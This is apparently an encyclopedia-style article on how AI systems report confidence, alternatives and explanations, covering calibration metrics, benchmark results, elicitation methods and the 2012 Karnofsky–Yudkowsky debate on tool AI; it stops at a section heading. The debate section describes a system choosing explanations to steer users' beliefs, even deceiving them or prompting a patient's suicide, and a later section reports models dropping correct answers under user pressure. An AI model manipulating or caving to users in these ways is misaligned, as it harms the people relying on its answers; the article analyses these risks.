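# Confidence, Alternative Answers and Explanations for Different Audiences in AI Systems

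## What an AI system can report besides its answer

An AI system that answers a question can also report how confident it is, which other answers remain possible, and why it arrived at the one it gave. It can word the explanation differently for a layperson and a specialist. Computer scientists have built such systems since the 1970s, at first for medical advice. Most current research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Diagnosis is still a common test case, since a doctor often has to act before the evidence shows which disease a patient has.

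In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name three diagnoses at once and give each a confidence, meaning the probability the model assigns to that diagnosis being correct. The paper shows the model's output for a patient who has a fever and coughs blood: tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30, bronchitis 0.30.

One patient cannot show whether a confidence of 0.40 is accurate, because a diagnosis given at 0.40 should turn out wrong more often than not. Checking it requires collecting many diagnoses given at 0.40 and seeing whether about 40% of them were correct. It also requires deciding what "correct" means. The dataset behind this example pairs each patient with a list of plausible diagnoses, and an answer counts as correct if it is on the list. So the model learned to estimate the chance that tuberculosis belongs on such a list, but a doctor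 would naturally read 0.40 as the chance that the patient has tuberculosis.

The model's alternatives may not be the right ones. The three numbers add up to 1, so if exactly one diagnosis could be true, they would leave nothing for lung cancer or any other disease the model did not name. Puri and colleagues also give a longer case, a 61-year-old man with bloody cough, stabbing chest pain, fever and a history of heart failure. The reference list for his case has nine entries, including pneumonia, tuberculosis, a lung tumour, angina and acid reflux. The model answered pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20. Its top answer is not on the list. Since several answers can be correct at once, accurate numbers for the other two, judged by the list, would both be close to 1.

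An AI system that ranks possible diagnoses may need to report them differently to doctors and patients. A doctor can use the ranked list to choose the next test. A patient may read "tuberculosis 0.40" as a diagnosis, and may find a sentence about what happens next more useful than three probabilities. Any shorter version leaves something out, though, so a person or a system has to choose what to omit.

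An explanation may not reflect how the model produced its answer. The reasoning the model generated before its answer described bronchitis as possible "but less so" and ranked it third, behind pneumonia, yet the model then gave both the same number. The reasoning and the numbers cannot both be a good account of what the model computed, and possibly neither is. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. The paragraph about bronchitis reads well enough, which is evidence that it is plausible but not that it is faithful.

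### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate routine picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the routine picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. For example, if "tuber" has probability 0.50 as the next token and "culosis" has probability 0.98 after "tuber", then "tuberculosis" has probability 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49.

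Sampling means picking each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The lower a setting called temperature, the more strongly sampling favours likely tokens. Someone who can't see the probabilities can still roughly estimate how likely the model is to give each answer by asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers.

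Developers train such a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model generates responses to a prompt, and a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. For questions with a known answer, developers often use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

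That reward also discourages a model from giving alternative answers. Suppose that each patient has exactly one right diagnosis, and that among patients with a certain set of symptoms, 40% have tuberculosis, 30% have pneumonia and 30% have bronchitis. A model that gives the three diagnoses in those proportions receives an average reward of 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.30² = 0.34 per question, while a model that always answers "tuberculosis" receives 0.40. Training therefore pushes the model towards repeating its best guess, even though the other diagnoses remain just as likely. Puri and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model this way and got only three distinct diagnoses from 30 samples on one medical question. Counting such a model's answers is a rather poor way to judge how uncertain a diagnosis is.

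Many recent models also generate a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text before the final answer. Reinforcement learning usually shapes the trace, because the reward for a correct final answer reinforces the whole response, including the trace. The trace consists of ordinary tokens, and since each new token depends on all the text before it, the trace can affect the answer. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a given answer did depend on the reasons in its trace.

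The confidences in the tuberculosis example are also text. The model first wrote "TB maybe 0.4" in its trace, then repeated the number in its final answer. It generated "0.40" the same way it generated the word "tuberculosis", not by reading an internal measure of confidence, so the number need not match the probability the model gave to the word.

### Certainty factors and cited rules

Builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as if-then rules. The best-known medical system is MYCIN, which advised on the diagnosis and treatment of meningitis and blood infections. Shortliffe and Buchanan devised certainty factors for it in the mid-1970s, and according to Heckerman's *The Certainty Factor Model*, these became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

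A certainty factor is a number attached to a rule or a conclusion, where 1 means certainly true and −1 means certainly false. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* gives a rule that if the patient has alcoholic cirrhosis of the liver, the veins of the oesophagus are likely (0.7) to be enlarged. To apply the rule, a system like MYCIN would first work out the certainty of every possible state of the liver, producing a list of candidates with a number for each. The language model printed roughly this kind of list for the patient coughing blood.

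The 0.7 is an estimate from doctors, not a frequency counted from patients. As Adams describes in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, the system's builders asked doctors how strongly a piece of evidence tends to prove or disprove a hypothesis. Heckerman recalls that many AI researchers of the time doubted that probability theory was practical for such systems, and certainty factors offered an alternative. Shortliffe himself later moved away from them. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, sets out the method's theoretical and practical limits and recommends belief networks, which look similar but follow the rules of probability.

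MYCIN could also explain its reasoning by citing the rules it had used. Its developers wanted this partly to help the program gain acceptance. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both experts and laypeople to trust a program more readily if it could explain its actions. Wallis and Shortliffe, who in 1982 described a program that fitted its explanations to the user's expertise, list four purposes for explanations: helping builders find errors, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading users to take unexpected advice, and teaching them what they do not know. An explanation can serve one of these purposes without serving the others, so one that persuades users may not help builders find errors.

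MYCIN's rule citations were accurate, since it had really applied the rules it displayed, but they explained little. Wallis and Shortliffe show MYCIN recommending carbenicillin together with a second antibiotic for a dangerous blood infection. The rule produced the right prescription but left out that the two drugs work better in combination, so a novice could read it and still not know why there were two. Users could also type WHY when MYCIN asked for information. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the program treated this as the question "how is this information useful?" and looked up the rule that needed it. It could not explain why the rule itself was sound, because the doctors' knowledge of that had not been put into the program. A language model, by contrast, can produce a fluent medical justification for nearly anything, but it has no list of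 applied rules against which a reader could check the justification.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

The display of scored options came up in a 2012 argument about the safety of AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the institute, which worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

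Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one in a form the user can understand. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Watson, the IBM system that had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could work the same way by displaying its top candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky described the tool's program as two steps. It first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. It then summarises that calculation for a person, including the action's likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

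Karnofsky therefore saw no reason to expect a tool's summary to mislead on purpose. A tool may misinterpret the question or score the options badly and rank the wrong one first. But neither of its steps is an instruction to bring anything about in the world, and no part of it gains from what the user believes, so he thought it a category error to speak of such a program as wanting something. The argument requires that the calculation and the summary be separate steps, and that the summary come from a fixed procedure that does not itself pursue a goal. He believed that nearly all modern software met the first condition, and he later made the second explicit in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply.

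Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, objected in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that Karnofsky had named the summary step without saying how it would work. The full calculation can be available and still be useless to the person who asked. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the true answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences, with a numerical rating at the end of each. Similarly, if a system claims that a certain DNA sequence codes for a protein that cures cancer, people could not even verify for themselves that the protein would fold as the system predicts.

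Yudkowsky argued that the obvious fix, requiring plans that people can understand, brings the danger back. To select explanations for their effect on the user, a system has to model the user and predict what each explanation would lead him to believe. If the system aims only at accurate beliefs, it can still cause harm by telling the truth. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system predicts his reaction and tells him that he will certainly die soon. He then ends his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the system aims at a good outcome instead, it may tell the user something false because acting on it leads to an outcome that the system rates as good.

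Karnofsky's proposed solution, in the comments, was to print the plan and answer questions about its effects with fixed algorithms that pursue no goal. Yudkowsky did not call this impossible in general, but he thought it would at least be hard to translate a superhuman plan into human terms without reasoning about what humans understand. He also raised a difficulty unrelated to deceit. Every action has an enormous number of consequences, and someone asking about the effects wants to hear about the ones that matter to him. If one way of rescuing a grandmother from a burning house destroys her music collection and another does not, a useful summary has to include that difference, and a program can only pick it out if it takes into account that people care about music.

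Karnofsky replied that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome such problems. He couldn't understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the map on the screen let him follow its predictions. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he argued that anyone would struggle to find out why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good interfaces for that purpose. Neither of them had checked, and the exchange largely ended there.

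Later events have supported Yudkowsky's view of how difficult the summary is. Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had revised his views on AI risk, and he gave his reasons in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He wrote there that deep learning and reinforcement learning seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve, and that reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools. He did not rule out tools, but he thought they were more likely to prove infeasible than he had before.

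The model that answered "tuberculosis 0.40" resembles Karnofsky's tool in showing ranked candidates with a score for each, but it lacks the separation his argument relied on. One process generates the reasoning, diagnoses and confidences token by token, and training has adjusted all of it to earn reward. This does not make the display deceptive, because Puri and colleagues scored the diagnoses and confidences against reference lists, so readers' beliefs did not affect the model's reward. Rewarding answers for satisfying the patient would create an incentive to influence what the patient believes, and the output could look the same.

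## When a stated probability is right

Researchers have several ways of scoring a model's confidences over many answers, and the scores can disagree. The most common requirement is calibration. A system is calibrated if, for every confidence c, the answers it gives at that confidence are correct a fraction c of the time:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 70 right, and answers another 100 with confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right. It is calibrated at 0.6 but overconfident at 0.9, where its accuracy is 20 percentage points below its stated confidence.

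Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and weights it by the group's share of all answers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here n is the number of answers and nₖ is the number in group k. For this model, ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

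The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence pᵢ of each answer and its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

At confidence 0.9, a correct answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the first hundred answers average 0.25. The second hundred average 0.24, so the overall score is 0.245.

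Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and neither measure shows it directly. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks the answers no better than chance. The table keeps the 200 answers the same and changes only the stated confidence.

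| Confidence stated for the two hundreds | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |

A model that states 0.65 every time is perfectly calibrated, because 130 of the 200 answers are correct, but the user can't tell from it which answers to doubt. The overconfident model has the worst Brier score of the three, yet its probabilities are more informative than a constant 0.65. A user who knew its record could read 0.9 as 0.7 and get the probabilities in the second row, but no such correction can make the constant 0.65 in the third row more informative.

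The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has probability q of being correct, the expected penalty for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second term doesn't depend on the stated probability, so a low Brier score can come from good calibration or from questions whose outcome is easy to predict. A model that guesses at random among four options and states 0.25 scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which is better than any row of the table, though the model is right far less often. A model that gave only wrong answers, each at confidence 0, would score a perfect 0. Because the score measures the stated confidence, it has to be read alongside accuracy.

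*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) lists other weaknesses of ECE: it is not a proper score, it depends on how the evaluator forms the groups, and it comes out too high when groups are small. An answer at 0.7 in a group of its own produces a gap of 0.3 or 0.7 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. ECE can also come out too low when groups are too wide. If a model is right 60% of the time at 0.9 and 90% of the time at 0.6, a group with equal numbers of both has an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.75, so the measured error is zero.

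Figures from different evaluations are therefore hard to compare. Some evaluators take the square root of the average squared gap, which gives 0.14 instead of 0.10 for the first row above. Brom's Brier score adds up the squared errors for every option, not just the chosen one, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.

### What the number refers to

Brom gives the example of a program that might ask a model where to send a customer's message and receive a single answer, "billing, 0.97". Brom argues that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and doesn't describe any single one. In the table above, for example, one calibrated model gives an answer from the first hundred a probability of 0.70 and another gives it 0.65, and both numbers are right by the definition.

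Suppose those hundred answers consist of 50 about arithmetic, all correct, and 50 about dates, of which 20 are correct. A model that could tell the two kinds apart would state 1.0 for arithmetic and 0.4 for dates, instead of 0.70 for all of them. The right probability therefore depends on which cases the model can distinguish, even though each answer is simply right or wrong. A stated 0.7 can still support a policy, because someone who acts on every answer given at 0.7 will be wrong three times in ten. If a mistake is ten times as bad as the effort of a check, that person should check every answer, since skipping a check has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 times that effort. The other cases matter even to a patient with one decision to make, because they are the only evidence that the number deserves any weight, though the best he can ask for is that they resemble his own.

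Readers can also misunderstand what a confidence refers to. A model asked whether a fair coin will land heads might answer "yes" with confidence 0.5. If asked for the probability of heads, it should answer "one half" with confidence close to 1. Both are good answers, but a reader who sees only the confidence in the second answer could mistake it for the chance of heads. The same confusion could arise if a model puts a patient's chance of tuberculosis at 30% and adds that it is 90% confident. The 90% is the model's confidence in its estimate, and evaluators would need to decide how close an estimate has to be to count as correct.

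Software developers use the word "confidence" for different quantities. Brom tested Jev and Laya, two models that choose among options written by the caller and assign a probability to each. If the model gives 0.70 to "yes" and 0.30 to "no" on a yes-or-no question, Jev returns a confidence of 0.40, because its formula rescales the top probability so that a pure guess counts as 0. Laya returns the 0.70 as "answer confidence", but its "confidence" measures how concentrated the probabilities are, and is about 0.12 here. Of these three numbers, a program can treat only the 0.70 as the chance of being right, and only if the model is calibrated.

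### How well calibrated current models are

The early evidence on language models was mixed. According to the review in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), studies from 2022 found that models could state calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. Later work found that models were frequently overconfident and that training on human preferences distorted their internal probabilities. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies several times.

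ConfidenceBench tests 15 models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2025 and early 2026, using 200 private multiple-choice questions. Each model picks one of four options and states a probability from 0 to 100. The questions are split equally among spatial puzzles, calculations, questions asking for a particular word in a well-known book, and questions that are close to unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

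Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Nearly all its stated confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial and word questions. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

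ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 82.7% correct, is not the best calibrated. That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, as the two leaders' scores are the same to three decimals, and a Brier score doesn't isolate calibration anyway. Opus 4.6, which the paper calls best calibrated, was underconfident on all four kinds of question. The scores do show good discrimination. Had Gemini stated 0.827 for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated with a Brier score of 0.143, so to reach 0.103 it must have given its wrong answers lower numbers.

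The comparison with people rests on only one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question and scored 0.105. The paper gives the volunteer's overall accuracy as 70.5%, but its figures for the four equal-sized categories average 66%.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration on a different task, filling gaps in mathematical proofs. The ECE was 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, with higher values for the other models tested. These three models differed more at the highest confidence level, where the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. That difference matters to anyone who wants to accept only the most confident answers.

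Calibration looks much worse on the exam that *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced, which has 2,500 expert-written questions across dozens of subjects. Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, asks each model for an answer and a confidence, and publishes the root-mean-square calibration error. Scale's figures below come from the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* for February 2026, and from an earlier version of *Humanity's Last Exam* for the two 2025 models at the top.

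| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 21.64 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.32 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.37 | 67 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.64 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.44 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.90 | 50 |

By November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had reached 54.80% accuracy, with a calibration error of 39. The runner-up had 46.50% accuracy and the lowest calibration error of any model listed, at 20.

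Calibration error can fall without a model getting better at judging its own answers. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by 24 points and calibration error fell by 22, which is roughly what would happen if the newer model answered more questions correctly but kept stating the same high confidence. The November runner-up is a different case, because its average confidence was at most about 67%, while the upper limit for the leader is 94%. Both limits follow because the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy cannot be larger than its root-mean-square error.

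The exam also exaggerates the problem, because its creators kept only questions that several leading models of the time had failed. Selecting questions this way makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. For example, the model that stated 0.7 and 0.6 above got 70 questions wrong. On those questions alone, its average confidence is 0.64 and its accuracy is zero. Newer models weren't used in the filtering, but they probably find many of the same questions hard. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's team partly replicated the finding. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, which makes it look overconfident.

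Other benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer when it should. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) asks factual questions and subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. Its main index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. If right and wrong answers carry equal weight, as that scale implies, a model does best by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The index therefore tests whether confidence falls on the correct side of 50%, but can't distinguish a model that treats a 55% chance as 95% from one that treats it as 55%.

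A second figure, the hallucination rate, is the share of questions a model gets wrong out of those it doesn't know the answer to. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy, 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 with the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. By June, the lowest listed rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. A model can reach such a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate is a good sign only alongside reasonable accuracy.

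Developers sometimes describe the problem without using any of these measures. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Calibration error would not necessarily reflect this, since some of those answers may have been correct.

### When the questions change

These figures are all averages over a set of questions, and a model can be calibrated on average while being miscalibrated on every part of the set. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of cardiology and dermatology questions, always states 0.65, and is right 90% of the time in cardiology and 40% in dermatology. Its ECE is 0, but dermatology patients would get answers that are wrong far more often than stated. Calculating ECE separately for each subject would reveal this, but only for the subjects someone thought to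 separate, and each split leaves fewer answers per group.

Brom's experiments show how a business can go wrong by relying on such a number. Suppose a company lets a model decide alone whenever its confidence is above some threshold, sends the remaining cases to a person, and promises that 95% of the model's own decisions will be correct. The obvious way to set the threshold is to choose a value at which the model's accuracy on a sample of past cases reaches the target. Thresholds chosen this way missed the target in 147 of 190 evaluations, even though the new cases came from the same source as the sample. When many thresholds are tried, the one that looks good enough is often one where the model happened to do unusually well on the sample. A stricter procedure called Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only on strong statistical evidence, met the target in all 190.

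No procedure of this kind protects against cases that differ from the sample. Brom set a threshold for Jev on English requests and then applied it to 51 other locales (languages as used in particular regions), and the 95% guarantee held in eight of them. Guarantees that had held on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing errors, and a single typo could change a decision made at a probability of 0.9999. On newly collected test items, the stricter procedures, including Learn then Test, met the guarantee in four of six cases.

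Calibration and discrimination do not always deteriorate together. Brom cites work by Fadli and colleagues on Indonesian regional languages, in which Jev's calibration error did not grow but its confidence became worse at distinguishing correct answers from errors. Anyone monitoring only ECE would have missed this. Results for the same model can also conflict. Deußer and colleagues found Jev well calibrated across 37 datasets, while Sharma and colleagues found it consistently underconfident on a synthetic dataset. Both findings can be true because a model's calibration depends on the questions it is asked.

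When questions get harder, a model's confidence may fall by much less than its accuracy. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared open models' results on AIME, a mathematics competition, with their results on the harder Humanity's Last Exam. QwQ-32B's accuracy dropped from 87% to 11%, but the assertiveness of its wording when reasoning, rated by another model on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. Three estimates of its internal confidence fell by between 0.07 and 0.19. A smaller DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 63% to 6%, and its assertiveness from 0.83 to 0.68.

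These ratings are averages over individual steps of reasoning, so they do not measure the calibration of the final answer. If a chain has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, a model could reasonably sound sure of each one, but all ten would be right only 35% of the time. Still, a user who judged the answers by the tone of the reasoning would have had little warning that nearly nine in ten were wrong.

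### When the user disagrees

Most calibration tests end after one answer. In a conversation, the user may object, and the model may change its answer, its confidence or both. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring ECE separately at each turn. By this standard, a model that abandons a correct answer after the user objects can still be calibrated if its confidence in the new answer is suitably low.

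Zhang and colleagues asked small open models questions, then replied to each answer with a message meant to make the model change it. They measured confidence by the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, ECE rose from 6% to 26% on the trivia set TriviaQA, from 7% to 22% on science questions, and from 24% to 35% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The model switched from a right answer to a wrong one far more often than the reverse. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the answer had gone from right to wrong.

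Asking the model to state its confidence did not solve the problem. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Llama's stated confidence rose from 22% to 42%. Gemma 2 9B lost much less calibration on the same questions, and on Natural Questions the ECE of its stated confidence was already 48% and barely changed. These are small models from 2024, and the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

How much a user's objection should lower a model's confidence depends on how much more often he objects to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model gives an answer with confidence 0.7 to a user who objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If he objects, the probability that the answer is right falls to (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.37. A user who objects to every answer gives the model no information by objecting, so the probability stays at 0.7. Zhang and colleagues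 sent persuasive messages whether or not the first answer was right, which is closer to the second case. A model calibrated on their conversations could therefore be too confident after objections from people who usually object for good reason.

They also tried a remedy that leaves the language model unchanged. A small additional network reads the model's internal activations and outputs a confidence, which they trained to match the accuracy of similar answers at the same turn. For Llama on TriviaQA, this reduced the second-turn error from 26% to 2%. The network assigns a lower confidence when the model has probably been talked out of a correct answer, but it does not stop the model from giving in.

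## Where the stated confidence comes from

An evaluator can get a confidence score from a language model in four main ways: reading the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, asking the model whether its answer is true, sampling many answers and counting how many agree, or asking the model to state a number. These methods can give widely different scores for the same answer.

Suppose a doctor tells a model about the patient with a fever and a bloody cough, asks which one disease is responsible, and gets the answer "tuberculosis". As before, 40% of patients with these symptoms have tuberculosis, so a model with no other information should report a confidence of 0.40.

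### Four ways to get a number

The model already computes token probabilities to write its answer. For a multiple-choice question, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) ends the prompt with a phrase such as "Final answer:" and reads the log-probability the model assigns to each option's label as the next token. The softmax function then turns these into probabilities that add up to 1 over the options.

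Free-text answers often have several tokens. Multiplying their probabilities earlier gave 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49 for "tuberculosis", but this method gives longer answers lower scores just for being long, so some evaluators take an average instead. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, uses the mean token probability, which here would be 0.74. Both numbers depend on the wording. If the model would have written "TB" in 21% of cases, that lowers the probability of "tuberculosis" even though the diagnosis is the same. Token probabilities require no extra computation, but the developer has to make them available. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) could test a commercial model only with methods that needed no more than its 20 highest-scoring tokens.

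The second method is called P(True), and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) traces it to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. The evaluator shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability that the next token is "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of variants such as "True" and "TRUE", and does the same for "False". If the totals are 0.81 and 0.09, with the rest on other words, the share of "True" is 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90. This method requires one more short run of the model and, again, access to token probabilities. The result may also depend on whether the prompt presents the answer as the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares such prompts with ones in which the user supplies the answer, and finds that models are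 overconfident in answers presented as their own.

Sampling needs only the text of the answers. If the doctor asks the question 100 times and gets "tuberculosis" 49 times, "TB" 21 times, "pneumonia" 20 times and "bronchitis" 10 times, the agreement is 0.70, counting the first two as the same answer. This takes 100 runs instead of one, and someone has to decide which answers are equivalent. Agreement is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right when a model repeats the same mistake, as a model trained to give only its best guess may do.

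*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that ten samples per question separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. That score came from counting how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires the answer key. It shows that the small model tested, Gemma 3 4B, tends to get the same questions right every time. A user without the answer key can only count how many samples agree, and should expect a less accurate separation.

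Verbalized confidence is the easiest method for most users, since it adds a few tokens to the reply and works in any chat window. The doctor asks "how confident are you?" and the model writes, say, 95%. The reply may not contain a usable number. Ferdous got one from the small model SmolVLM in only one of five trial attempts. The number can also change when the doctor asks again. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked a Claude model to rate the same answers repeatedly, and its ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.021 on one set of questions and 0.127 on a harder one. Rewording the prompt, for instance from "confidence" to "certainty", can change the rating too, although *Calibration Is Not Enough* found larger models more stable.

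| Method | Confidence in "tuberculosis" | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.49 multiplied, 0.74 averaged | None | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | 0.90 | One short run | Token probabilities |
| Sampling agreement | 0.70 | One run per sample | Text only |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.95 | A few tokens | Text only |

One model could produce all of these numbers without inconsistency. The 0.49 is the chance of a particular wording, the 0.70 is how often the model gives a particular diagnosis, and the other two are its assessments of a finished answer. None equals the 0.40 the doctor needs.

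Studies disagree about which method works best. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities worked better for less common questions, while Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among samples worked better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that the ranking can change depending on how the methods are measured, even if the answers are the same.

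The difficulty of the questions also matters. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence on hard questions was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same answers. On easier tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, neither stated confidence nor token probabilities were consistently better calibrated. A developer choosing between them would have to test both on the questions the system will face.

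### Matching the world or matching the model

A stated confidence can match how often the answers are right, which is calibration, or it can match the model's own internal uncertainty. The second standard is faithful confidence. Gani and colleagues measure it for each step of a model's reasoning as

faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

where D is how decisive the wording sounds and C is an estimate of the model's internal confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

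A model's stated confidence can be calibrated without being faithful to its internal confidence. Suppose the earlier model that was better at arithmetic than at dates has an internal confidence of 1.0 on arithmetic and 0.4 on dates, but states 0.7 every time. The stated confidence is calibrated, but it differs from the internal confidence by 0.3 on every answer.

Ferdous found something similar when Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, identified dishes in photographs. On photographs that he shrank and enlarged again, it was right 92% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged close to that, between 0.87 and 0.90. Its mean token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95, while its stated confidence did no better than chance. There were only 100 photographs, so this comparison rests on eight wrong answers.

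The reverse happened when Ferdous severely darkened the photographs. Accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below chance for four options, but the model's stated confidence still averaged 0.87. Its mean token probability had dropped by only 0.06, so the stated and internal confidence agreed fairly well, though both were far too high.

The same pattern appears in the small DeepSeek model that kept its assertive wording on Humanity's Last Exam while getting only 6% of the answers right. Gani and colleagues' three estimates of its internal confidence had averages between 0.65 and 0.73, close to the average of 0.68 for its wording. Individual steps matched less closely, but making the wording more faithful to the model's internal confidence would still have done little to warn a reader about the wrong answers.

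Faithfulness also depends on what counts as internal confidence. For QwQ-32B on the same exam, Gani and colleagues estimated 0.82 from its internal activations, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from sampling. Its wording scored 0.55, which is close to the token-probability estimate but far below the activation estimate. Calibration doesn't have this ambiguity once someone has decided which answers are correct.

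Calibration is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to order a test, but faithfulness matters more for understanding why a model states a particular confidence. A model could state 0.95 because it has evaluated the answer, or because numbers like 0.95 are common in its training text. Only in the first case would there be reason to expect the number to fall when the model cannot answer a question.

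### How Gemma 3 27B computes its rating

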